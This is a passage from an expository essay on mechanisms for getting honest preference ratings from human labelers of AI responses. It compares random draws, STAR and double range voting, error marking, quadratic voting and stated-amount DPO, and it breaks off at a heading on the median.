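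Recent work on strategic raters has used other methods. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats workers as players in a long game and aims to weight their feedback so that honesty brings them more influence or pay over time. The discussion of feedback collection in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers strategyproof training methods and payments that reward truthful answers when nobody can check them. No published study seems to have tested a random final set with people rating AI responses. The case for using one rests on proofs about voting and on practice in economics experiments.

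### Would raters believe in the draw, and would they care?

Raters would have to believe that the draw is binding. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (Kaji, 2026) shows why, using a trial design in which participants name the treatment they prefer and a lottery weighted towards that treatment assigns one. This gives them a reason to name their favourite honestly. But if they can switch after the draw, no lottery can give them a strict reason to rank the other treatments honestly, because they never have to accept any of them.

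With preference data, the developer could undermine the draw by later using the scores for responses that weren't drawn. Ratings are expensive, and developers often reuse them. If raters suspect that those scores will later be averaged, they again have a reason to exaggerate. To prevent this, a developer might have to delete the scores or promise not to train on them, and so give up most of the data it paid for.

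Raters' belief in the exact odds matters less when they vote on a random pair than in the quadratic lottery, because any chance that the vote counts is enough. In the lottery, a rater who doubts the stated odds may have a different best report.

A random draw encourages honest ratings only if raters care about the result. In an economics experiment, participants care because they take home the item drawn. A contractor with no stake in the result lacks that reason to be honest, but also has no reason to exaggerate. The draw only has to influence raters who want to steer the model, and they do care which response wins. Its effect on them would still be small for any one prompt. If the draw picks one of five raters and one of six pairs, a particular false ordering has a 1 in 30 chance of mattering, and then it changes one label among perhaps a hundred thousand.

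Feige and Tennenholtz suggest a way to make the outcome matter more to each participant. In their example, a company wants to give all its employees gift certificates for the same store. It runs a responsive lottery for each person in a small sample, gives them the certificate their lottery selects, and uses their reports to choose the store for everyone else. An AI company could similarly let a sample of users keep the version of a chatbot that their own lottery selected, and use their scores to decide what to offer everyone else. This should encourage honest scores from users who care only about their own chatbot. An activist who wants to change what other people read would care little about the prize and exaggerate anyway.

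Drawing responses at random also can't elicit a preference that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether ratings express preferences before asking how to combine them. The rater whose scores for the same reply to "Hello" varied so widely had no stable order to report, and could have reported any order without losing anything that mattered to them.

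## What does rating in two stages achieve?

A vote on a random pair removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the developer has to ignore most of the scores. Rating in two stages is an attempt to use more of them. The developer collects or uses judgments in two steps with different tasks or consequences. In some designs, the second step changes what a rater can gain by exaggerating. Others only change how raters think, for example by having them look for mistakes in an answer before they score it.

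### Scoring, then a vote between the two leaders

STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff", is an election method that changes the incentive to give extreme scores. Voters give each candidate from zero to five stars, and the two candidates with the highest totals go into a final. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist it scored higher. The same scores serve both steps, so voters fill in only one ballot. The method's advocates point out in STAR Voting's *Is scoring subjective?* that someone who gave the finalists 0 and 1 stars still has a full vote in the final. A ballot that scores both finalists equally counts as "no preference" (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023, *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*).

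This treatment of ties can hurt a rater who exaggerates. The earlier rater, who values responses A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 4 and 0, did best with scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 when the developer only added up the scores. Suppose the developer now adds a final, in which a tie goes to the response with the higher total. Four other raters have given the responses totals of 24, 28, 15 and 12. Two of them prefer A to B, and two prefer B to A.

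| The fifth rater's scores | Totals for A, B, C and D | Final between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4, 0 (honest) | 34, 35, 19, 12 | A wins by 3 to 2 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 34, 38, 15, 12 | 2 to 2, so B wins |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 34, 37, 16, 12 | A wins by 3 to 2 |

If the rater gives both leaders the top score, the rater has no vote in the final, and B wins instead of A. But the rater can give scores of 10, 9, 1 and 0, which exaggerate nearly as much, and still vote in the final. The final therefore discourages tied scores more than extreme ones. Avoiding ties limits exaggeration more on a short scale. With zero to five stars, the most extreme way to keep four responses in order is 5, 4, 1 and 0, and a rater can't score seven responses without a tie because there are only six possible scores.

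Exaggeration still pays when it decides which responses reach the final. Suppose the other four raters give these scores instead.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total if the fifth rater honestly gives 10, 7, 4, 0 | 22 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Total if the fifth rater gives 10, 9, 1, 0 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 30 |

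If the fifth rater is honest, C and D reach the final and D wins three votes to two, although this rater thinks D is worthless. If the rater exaggerates, B replaces C in the final and beats D three votes to two.

A voter can even gain by giving their favourite a zero. *STAR voting* (Smith, 2018), a critique whose author admits to being biased against the method, gives an example with 16 voters. In one version, the first 15 have given H 43 points, F 40 and S 36. The last voter likes F best, S second and H least by far. If this voter honestly gives F five stars, F reaches the final and loses to H, nine votes to seven. If the voter instead gives S five stars and F none, S finishes one point ahead of F, reaches the final and beats H by the same margin.

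Such cases may be rare. Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections, each with six candidates and 101 voters who had seen a rough opinion poll. For each tactic, they switched voters to it one at a time until the winner changed. They then measured the last voter's gain as a share of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. The best tactic in STAR voting, exaggerating scores upwards while keeping the candidates in order, gained about 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best tactic in approval voting, the two-level form of score voting. In STAR voting, giving one's favourite less than full support lost more than it gained.

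Wolk runs an organisation that campaigns for some of the methods in this comparison. Also, most people who rate AI responses work in much smaller groups than the simulated voters and see no polls. One person's scores change the finalists far more often with five raters than with 101, but the rater has less information about how to use that influence.

The final helps most when only one side exaggerates. Suppose three raters honestly give A a 5 and B a 7, while two activists give A a 10 and B a 0. A wins on totals, by 35 to 21, but B wins the final by three votes to two. Smith credits this argument to Quinn, but in about 20 years of looking has seen no evidence that only one side exaggerates in real elections. One-sided exaggeration may be more common in preference data, where a campaign could recruit raters who all want the same thing.

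The final also ignores how strongly voters prefer one candidate to the other. In another of Smith's examples, 51% of voters give A five stars, C four and B none, while the other 49% give B five, C four and A none. For every 100 voters, C has 400 points and A has 255, but A beats C in the final by 51 votes to 49. Almost half the voters get the candidate they like least, even though everyone gave C four stars.

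### Holding the second vote later

Smith prefers to hold the final as a separate vote. With only two options left, nobody has a reason to vote dishonestly. But a separate final makes exaggerating in the first round safer. A rater can give both A and B a 10, then vote for A if both reach the final. In STAR voting, that rater's tied scores would count for neither option in the final. In Smith's simulations, score voting with a separate final did better than score voting alone only if more than about three quarters of voters were strategic.

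*Bipartisan/Range Voting in Two Rounds Reaches a Promising Balance* (2023) proposes a ranking round followed, if needed, by a scoring round. If one candidate beats each of the others head to head on the voters' rankings, that candidate wins. Otherwise the majority's preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Voters then score a small set of leading candidates, usually three, in a second round.

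Scoring only a few candidates limits how much influence a voter can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a voter values six candidates at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the second and third are the front-runners. Honest scores put these two 0.2 apart, but the voter can score them 1 and 0 instead and have five times as much influence over which of them wins. With three evenly spaced candidates, the honest gap between neighbours is 0.5, so exaggerating can only double the voter's influence.

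The paper acknowledges that voters can still exaggerate in the second round. To discourage false rankings in the first round, it recommends leaving time between the rounds and banning polls about the second, so that nobody can predict who would gain from a circle. A developer could easily keep raters' answers private, but it would be harder to call raters back for a second round, especially those who do a few tasks and leave.

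### A second ballot that rewards honesty

Double range voting, whose main idea dates from 2009, asks raters for two sets of scores and gives them a reason to be honest in one of them. Range voting is another name for score voting. The rules of double range voting, applied to AI responses, are as follows.

1. Each rater scores every response twice. On the strategic ballot, raters can score however they like. On the honest ballot, the developer asks for their true opinions.
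2. The developer averages the strategic ballots to find the top three responses.
3. The developer sets up a gamble between the second and third responses. The third response's chance of winning the gamble, $p$, is the share of strategic ballots that score it above the second.
4. The honest ballots decide whether the group prefers the leader or the gamble. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are a rater's honest scores for the top three, the ballot supports the leader when
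$$s_1 > p\,s_3 + (1-p)\,s_2$$
If at least half the ballots support the leader, it wins.
5. Otherwise, the leader still wins most of the time. But with a small probability $\varepsilon$, such as 1%, the developer draws one strategic ballot at random, and the second or third response wins, depending on which of them that ballot scores higher.

The honest ballots determine only whether the leader or the gamble wins. They don't affect the choice of the three responses or the value of $p$, so a false score can change the result only by moving the rater's vote to the option they like less.

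Suppose B is leading, A is second and D is third, and consider the rater who values A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 4 and 0. If 40% of the strategic ballots put D above A, the gamble is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ to this rater, which is less than the 7 that B is worth. If the rater had marked B down to 5 on the honest ballot, it would have counted as a vote for the gamble. If only 20% put D above A, the gamble is worth 8, which is more than B, but a rater who had raised B to 9 would have voted for B. Raters fill in the honest ballot before they know which responses will lead or what $p$ will be. With A at 10 and D at 0, only a score of 7 for B ensures that the rater's vote goes to the option they value more in every case.

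Scores of 5, 3.5, 2 and 0 would always produce the same votes as 10, 7, 4 and 0. The honest ballot can therefore show that a rater places B closer to A than to D, but not how much the rater cares overall. Like the responsive lottery, the method assumes that people judge gambles by their expected value.

Because $\varepsilon$ is small, the usual leader nearly always wins, so the group loses much less than it would with a random pair. But a small $\varepsilon$ also gives raters little reason to take care over the honest ballot. The researchers who proposed the method acknowledged that their argument ignores the time and thought that honest scoring takes. One of them guessed that $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed one in a thousand for enough voters to be careful. Suppose a group has five raters, and four of them are each equally likely to support the leader or the gamble. Those four split evenly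 37.5% of the time, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the fifth rater's honest ballot decides the winner about once in 2,700 prompts.

The paper also warns against publishing the totals from the honest ballots, because some voters care which candidate wins this unofficial count and would exaggerate to influence it. A developer would have a similar problem if it trained the reward model on the honest scores.

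The developer could still use the honest ballots to measure exaggeration. A rater who gives 10, 10, 0 and 0 on one ballot and 10, 7, 4 and 0 on the other is probably exaggerating on the first, since an extreme response style would affect both. This comparison works only while it has no consequences for raters. If the developer excluded raters whose ballots differed, strategic raters would make their ballots match.

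### Choosing the best and worst before scoring

Survey researchers have tested a two-step task that does not change the incentive. People tend to rate nearly all personal values, such as security and self-respect, near the top of an importance scale. In two mail experiments with the general public, some respondents rated the values straight away, while others first picked the most and least important values and then rated them all. Those who picked first spread their scores out more and gave fewer scores near the top. Their ratings were also more consistently related to their answers to other questions.

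Two earlier experiments by the same researchers had similar results with lists of 9 and 18 values and with scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Ranking the whole list before rating it also spread the scores out.

The same method might help raters who give almost every chatbot answer a 4 out of 5. Picking the best and worst answers first makes them compare the answers, and their later scores may show differences they would otherwise have ignored. As with fixed endpoints, a strategic rater could still exaggerate the scores in the middle. The respondents had no result to influence, so the experiments measured bunching but not exaggeration.

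Another way to split a question is to ask whether A or B is better, then by how much. *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* studies such questions for attitudes that run between opposites, like dislike and like, and reports that seven-point scales measured these attitudes more accurately than scales with three, five or nine points. A rater who slightly prefers A can still exaggerate in the second answer by saying "much better".

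For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored both responses before saying which they preferred. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also tried inferring preferences from the differences between scores, without the second step, but reward models trained on these preferences did comparatively badly in early experiments. They suspect that people have different expectations when they score responses one at a time. No group gave preferences without scoring first, so it isn't known whether scoring first improved the preferences.

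### Marking errors before scoring

Machine translation researchers have studied a two-step task in more detail. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) asked evaluators to mark every error in a translation as minor or major, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Evaluators could see their marks when they chose the score.

The researchers compared this with an older method, in which trained specialists also sort each error into a category and a formula turns the errors into a score. Evaluators using each method judged English texts translated into German by twelve machine systems and one human. A typical evaluator took 34 seconds per passage with the new method and 49 with the old one. The correlation between different evaluators' scores was also higher with the new method, at 0.48 versus 0.28, where 1 is perfect. However, the old method's figure came from two studies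 with different software, which may have lowered it.

The new method was more consistent over time on one measure and less consistent on another. When the same evaluators repeated the task two months later, the correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.40 with the new method and 0.19 with the old one. On the second measure, which uses only the order of the scores, the new method scored 0.15 and the old one 0.21.

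Kocmi and colleagues took their scores for rating without marking errors from an earlier study instead of collecting new ones. The ranking of translation systems based on those scores matched a high-quality reference ranking less closely than the new method's ranking did. They had no comparable figures for time or agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking errors first makes evaluators agree more than scoring alone, or how much time it adds.

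The evaluators' final scores also ranked the systems more accurately than a formula based on the errors they had marked. To check attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Evaluators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time, but gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time. Some evaluators evidently noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking it.

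A later version adds written anchors and shows several translations at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it with professional translators, who judged Japanese translations of English news, videos and social media posts. Seeing three translations together instead of one cut the average time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per passage, and the average difference between two translators' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. When a translator judged the same translation twice, the difference between the two scores rose from 9.7 to 10.5 points, well within the margin of error. A stronger translation on the same screen slightly lowered the scores of the others. A strategic rater could not easily exploit this, because the developer decides which responses appear together.

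The choice of evaluators may matter more than the method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two groups that followed the same error-marking procedure. The better-qualified group spent about two and a half minutes on each passage and found 3.34 errors per passage, while the other group spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. Evaluators who finish quickly may therefore have missed most of the errors.

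Asking raters to mark errors could make strategic exaggeration easier to detect, as the speech scoresheet might. A rater who gives an explanation of the tides 5 out of 100 without marking any errors contradicts themselves, and one who invents an error points to specific words that someone else can check. Like hidden test items, this check works less well on contested subjects, where a rater can mark half an answer as a major error because they dislike its politics.

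### Locking an overall choice before the details

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used the opposite order to compare synthetic voices in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 raters made over 120,000 comparisons. They listened to two recordings of the same sentence and chose the first, the second, "both good" or "both bad". After the software locked that answer, they compared the same recordings on six qualities, including expressiveness, clarity of pronunciation and background noise.

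The researchers wanted the overall choice to reflect what raters had just heard. If raters had seen the detailed questions first, they might have constructed an overall answer to match. The lock prevents this, but it can't stop raters from adjusting their detailed answers to fit the choice they already made. Someone who has just chosen the first voice may call it clearer and livelier because they prefer it.

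Anand and colleagues trained a program to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers, and it was right 86.1% of the time in languages it had not been trained on. They take this as a sign that listeners use similar criteria across languages, but the accuracy would also be high if raters had chosen a voice first and then adjusted their detailed answers to match. The study had no group that answered the detailed questions first or could change the overall answer, so it cannot show how locking the overall answer affected agreement, time or the spread of answers.

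Whether raters should assess details first depends on what the developer wants to know. Translators who mark errors before scoring base the score on a careful reading, which suits a question about accuracy. Listeners who choose first give their immediate reaction, which may be a better guide to whether people will enjoy using a voice. The order may also change what raters prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the task, to none at all. A rater with a weak preference for a friendly answer may reverse it after spending two minutes looking for mistakes. If raters agree more after such a task, it may be because the task directed their attention to the same things, rather than because it revealed what they already wanted.

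### What the second step would have to decide

The tasks that only change how people think don't require developers to change how they train the model. Marking errors would suit factual answers, and picking the best and worst would suit raters who bunch their scores. These tasks are probably most useful with paid contractors, who are more likely to be careless than strategic. They may lead raters who want to steer the model to exaggerate more carefully.

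Scoring with a final is also easy to run, but it helps only when raters judge at least three responses to a prompt. With only two responses, both reach the final, and the procedure is a majority vote. The method, like a vote on a random pair, seems better suited to choosing between finished versions of a model than to producing data for a reward model, which learns from many results at once.

Double range voting could be used for the same choice, if the honest ballot had an effect that raters could see. In the proposal for double range voting, one suggestion for elections is that the backup candidate could serve a short term in office instead of having a small chance of a full one. An AI company could similarly release the leading version and, if raters preferred the gamble on their honest ballots, give 1% of users the second or third version, in the proportions the gamble specifies. Raters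 would then know that their honest scores had a small but certain effect, and wouldn't have to trust a random draw. The company would also have to keep those scores out of training.

Nobody seems to have tried this with people rating AI responses. The raters would need to care which version that 1% of users received, and someone who wants to influence what millions of people read might not. A contractor who doesn't care at all would probably copy the first ballot onto the second to finish faster.

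## Does it help to limit how much weight a rater can spend?

On an ordinary rating scale, a rater can give the top score to any number of responses. A developer can change this by limiting the total weight each rater has. The limit can be a fixed number of points, a budget in which each further vote uses more than the last, or a formula that rescales every rater's scores to the same average and spread.

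### One rater under three limits

The rater in the earlier example values responses A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 4 and 0 and thinks every pair is equally likely to be in a close contest. To this rater, an extra point is worth $19p$ for A, $7p$ for B, $-5p$ for C and $-21p$ for D. Suppose raters can also give negative points, which lower a response's total.

A rater with ten points to divide should put them all against D, where a point does the most good. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) describes the same result for large elections in which voters can divide votes among several proposals. Voters there typically do best by putting all their votes on one proposal. When a rater does this, the developer learns only what the rater cares about most.

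In quadratic voting, the number of credits a rater uses on a response is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. With 100 credits, the rater could cast ten votes against D, or five votes on each of the four responses. The rater does best by casting 6.4 votes for A, 2.4 for B, 1.7 against C and 7.1 against D. These numbers are proportional to how far each response's value is from the rater's average of 5.25.

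Rescaling lets raters score as usual. The developer then subtracts each rater's mean from their scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that 10, 7, 4 and 0 become 1.28, 0.47, −0.34 and −1.42. Samuel Merrill proposed this for elections in a 1988 book, and Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces the passage.

The table shows the rater's expected gain from three ways of using each limit. The figures are comparable only within a row.

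| Limit | In proportion to opinion | Equal strength for A and B, against C and D | Everything against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | $168p$ | $130p$ | $210p$ |
| 100 credits at a quadratic cost | $296p$ | $260p$ | $210p$ |
| Rescaled scores | $59p$ | $52p$ | $48p$ |

Reporting 10, 10, 0 and 0 gained this rater 19% when the developer added up the scores without rescaling them. With rescaling, the same report loses the rater 12%, as does the equivalent report under the quadratic cost.

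### Why squares reward honesty

Let $w_i$ be the worth of an extra vote for response $i$. If there are $n$ responses and every pair has the same probability $p$ of being in a close contest, then $w_i = np\,(u_i - \bar u)$, where $u_i$ is the response's value to the rater and $\bar u$ is the average value. The rater chooses votes $b_i$ to maximise $\sum w_i b_i$ while keeping $\sum b_i^2$ within the budget.

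A rater who has already cast $b_i$ votes pays about $2b_i$ credits for one more, so each credit spent there buys a gain of $w_i/2b_i$. If this ratio is higher for A than for B, the rater should move credits from B to A. The rater has no reason to move any more once the ratio is the same everywhere, which means that

$$b_i \propto w_i \propto u_i - \bar u$$

Rescaled scores $z_i$ always satisfy $\sum z_i^2 = n$, so rescaling imposes a quadratic budget of $n$ credits that every rater spends in full. The best rescaled scores are again proportional to $u_i - \bar u$, and a rater gets them by reporting $u_i$. Reporting 5, 3.5, 2 and 0 would work equally well, because those reports rescale to the same scores.

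Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that for a decision between two options, no other price works as reliably as charging $v^2$ for $v$ votes. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, a voter buys votes in proportion to the strength of their opinion raised to the power $1/(a-1)$, so votes are proportional to strength only when $a = 2$. With $a = 1.1$, someone who cares twice as much as another voter buys 1,024 times as many votes, so the voter with the strongest opinion dominates. With $a = 3$, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many.

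Neither a budget nor a scale that puts each rater's own best and worst options at its ends shows how much a rater cares overall. The philosophy paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equal variance, rather than equal ranges, as a way to give everyone an equal say. It also recommends rescaling across all decisions together, because rescaling within each one can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

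Developers who collect comparisons have a more immediate reason to follow that advice. When a rater scores only two responses, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, so adding up the raters' scores gives the same result as a majority vote. To keep any information about how strongly raters prefer one response, the developer has to apply the limit across many prompts.

### When some contests are closer than others

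The derivation assumed that every contest was equally likely to be close. If the rater instead thinks A and B are ten times as likely to be in a close contest as any other pair, the best votes with 100 credits are 8.4 for A, 3.7 against B, 0.9 against C and 3.8 against D. The rater's expected gain is then about 35% higher than with honest votes. With rescaling, the best scores are about 10 for A, 0.1 for B, 2.4 for C and 0 for D, which put B below C even though the rater prefers B.

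Merrill acknowledged that the scores that serve a voter best may not match the voter's opinions when some contests are more likely to be close than others. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues proved in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) that voters may even gain by supporting another option more strongly than their favourite.

When each prompt has two responses, limiting the total weight a rater can spend across prompts prevents such reversals, but raters can still misreport how strong their preferences are. Suppose a rater's preference has a strength of 8 on a medical question and 6 on a joke, and the rater has 100 credits. If the two results are equally likely to be close, the rater does best by casting eight votes on the medical question and six on the joke. If the result on the joke is three times as likely to be close, the best votes are about four on the medical question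 and nine on the joke. A developer who trained on those votes would conclude that the rater cared more than twice as much about the joke.

People may not calculate this closely. Casella and Sanchez asked Californians about four ballot propositions and promised $250 to an organisation supporting any that passed. In one group, 306 participants had a regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote. The researchers estimated that 63% put the bonus vote on the proposition they cared about most, and only 4% put it on the one with the closest result. However, participants could only guess which result would be closest.

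Another 313 participants used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or a single vote with a weight of 2. Forty percent chose the single vote. The researchers compared these choices with how participants had divided 100 points by importance, and found that participants strongly tended to concentrate their votes even when one priority was only modestly more important to them than the next. About half the choices did not fit the rule that best described the group. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argue that social and psychological forces would probably determine most real quadratic votes, because the theoretically best strategy is so complex.

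People seem to respond to how the limit is calculated. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017) describes an experiment in which voters adjusted a proposal along several dimensions, with a limit on the total change. Voters spread their changes more evenly when the limit applied to the sum of the squared changes than when it applied to the sum of their sizes.

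### Groups, extra accounts and repeated features

Quadratic voting also depends on each person acting alone. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but four accounts with 25 credits each can buy 5 votes apiece, or 20 in total. If every new account comes with its own 100 credits, ten accounts can cast 100 votes on one prompt.

Raters with separate budgets can get a similar advantage by trading votes. Suppose one rater casts nine votes on the first of two prompts and three on the second, while another casts three and nine. Each spends 90 credits. If both cast six votes on each prompt, the totals stay the same but each rater spends only 72, leaving each with 18 credits for more votes.

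Raters who disagree can save even more. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, spending 157 credits in total. If they cancel their opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the option still gets a total of 3 votes, but they spend only 5 credits. Georgescu and colleagues recommend making it impossible for voters to prove how they voted, so that nobody can check whether the others kept to a deal.

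*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimates how large a colluding group would have to be to do serious damage in a version of quadratic voting with real money. In a vote of California's whole population, three to seven of the most extreme voters might be enough if nobody expected them to collude. If others expected it and bought more votes in response, the group would need roughly a thousand members. One person posing as one or two dozen people could also do damage if nobody anticipated the fraud. These estimates are approximations rather than full proofs. Weyl expected the authorities to detect large schemes, but detection would be harder for a developer collecting ratings from anonymous users.

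In AI training, a rater may not need accomplices to get around the quadratic cost, because the cost applies to each prompt separately and a reward model learns from all the answers together. Someone who wants more bullet points can spend 100 credits on ten votes for a single bulleted answer, or on one vote for each of 100 bulleted answers. Spreading the credits gives bullet points ten times as many votes.

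### Do quadratic votes show what people care about?

To test whether a survey measures strength of opinion, researchers need another sign of how much people care. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) used what people did with money and effort. It surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies, such as gun control and the minimum wage. One group rated their support or opposition on an ordinary scale, a second group did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, and a third group divided 100 credits among the issues by quadratic voting.

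All respondents had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much to donate to campaigns on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered the questions again and could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to a stranger after learning which campaigns that person had supported.

The researchers measured the difference between the behaviour associated with the lowest and highest answers on each scale. For donations on gun control, this difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic voting than with the ordinary scale. For the tasks in the follow-up, it was at least twice as large with quadratic voting. Adding the importance question to the ordinary scale raised the difference by at most 50%, and none of those increases was statistically clear.

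Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers defined the ends of the scales. Few people cast as many as seven votes on one issue, whereas many chose the strongest answer on the ordinary scale, so the people at the top of the quadratic scale were a more select group. People using quadratic voting also had to watch a 90-second explanation, and about 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% of the others. Answering the questions took them about as long as it took people using the ordinary scale with the importance question.

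Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group, reports two experiments that used a similar measure. Participants said how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to each of several options, which were charities in one experiment and aspects of watching video in the other. Quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than answers on an ordinary scale did, and medium and large voting budgets worked better than small ones.

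*Quadratic voting in the wild* relied on signs such as respondents' engagement, which are weaker evidence of what people truly prefer. Respondents could not gain by outvoting others in any of these comparisons, so the results support quadratic voting as a measure of honest opinion but do not show that it restrains strategic raters.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured preference strength in AI preference data differently, by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. They argue that strength matters when choosing a model involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model gives safer medical advice and another spells better. A developer who cares most about medicine and one who cares most about spelling could agree on the better response to every prompt and still want different models.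 Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method can always find the preferred model from plain choices, because both developers would produce the same data.

The researchers hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, a labeler chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In some cases, labelers used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The researchers divided each labeler's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The labelers said that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing a response, but the researchers did not report a timed comparison.

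The amounts seemed sensible in the examples shown. One labeler valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family was valued at 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO, which ordinarily learns only which response the labeler preferred, to use these amounts. The new version minimises

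$$(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - w)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward implied by the language model and $w$ is the stated amount. On pairs held out from training, its squared error was 55.92% lower than that of ordinary DPO. This shows that the amounts contained a pattern the model could learn and that plain choices had missed much of it. But the error measures distance from the stated amounts themselves, so a model trained on consistently exaggerated amounts could also do well.

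The researchers also ran three training experiments. In the first, labelers compared two simple models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training with amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training with amounts succeeded in 91.7% and ordinary DPO in 33.3%, with ties counting as a success for both. This experiment is the most direct evidence that the amounts helped, although the researchers had piloted several versions and expanded this one after promising results.

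The second experiment used an existing reward model's scores in place of human opinions. Training on the size of the score differences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on their direction alone. The experiment shows how much accurate information about preference strength could help, but it didn't test whether people can supply it.

For the third, the researchers trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the labelers' real judgments.

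| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, when the difference is mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, when the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts made little difference to how often the model favoured the right response, but shifted its successes towards pairs that labelers considered important. An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified differences as substance or style. The Arena-Hard result is about 55% higher in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points higher in absolute terms, and the researchers gave no margins of error for this experiment. The benefit also depended on a training setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting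 point. At one value of this setting, the model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time with amounts and 50% without them. At another, it did so 34% of the time in both cases.

Labelers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, even if they overstated them. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the exaggeration if a labeler inflates every amount by the same factor. A labeler could still inflate only the amounts for bulleted answers, which would reduce the weight on other pairs, but they may not care about those pairs. The labelers probably had little reason to do this, since they were paid about $15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy, measured by agreement.

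Whitfill and Slocum defend asking raters to state amounts they won't have to pay, citing evidence that people state broadly similar amounts whether or not they have to pay. But that evidence is about how people value goods, and it doesn't show whether raters would state false amounts if doing so let them influence a model that others use.

### What real payments would need

A standard way to get people to state honestly how much they would pay for the better of two responses is to draw a price at random after they answer. If the price is no higher than the amount they stated, they pay the price and get the better response. Otherwise they pay nothing and get the worse one. Suppose the better response is worth $2 more to a user, who says $5, and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In the 30% of cases where the price falls between $2 and $5, the user overpays by $1.50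 on average, so exaggerating costs an average of 45 cents overall. Stating $2 avoids this loss, and the user still gets the better response whenever the price is below $2.

Asking raters to pay for the better response would work only if they wanted the answer. A contractor judging a stranger's question about data structures might truthfully offer nothing for a better response, however much better it was. A developer would need users with their own questions, money those users could keep if they didn't spend it, and a way to withhold the better response when the price was too high. Withholding it would be hard to justify if the worse response contained dangerous medical advice.

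Even then, the payment would cover only the user's own answer. If the developer also trained the model on the stated amounts, an activist might accept an expected loss of 45 cents in return for more influence. If the developer carried out only one purchase in 100, the expected loss would fall to less than half a cent.

The developer would have to charge for influence on the model itself to discourage the activist. When quadratic voting uses real money, each voter pays in proportion to the square of their votes, and the other voters split the money. But $5 means less to a rich rater than to a poor one, so wealth would affect whose opinions counted. Equal budgets of credits avoid that problem, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work combine willingness to pay with a fixed budget.

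A fixed budget is easiest to use when raters can see everything they might spend it on. Respondents in Cavaillé and colleagues' study could scroll through all ten issues and revise their votes. A labeler who judges 5,000 pairs one at a time can't know whether a more important pair is coming, and may run out of credits before reaching it. With rescaling, the labeler can score each pair as it comes, and the developer applies the limit after the last one.

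## Can the way scores are combined make exaggeration pointless?

In the earlier example of three raters with honest scores of 3, 6 and 6, the median is 6 whatever the first rater reports. A developer who takes the median instead of the mean gets this protection without redesigning the rating form or limiting anyone's points.

### What the median protects

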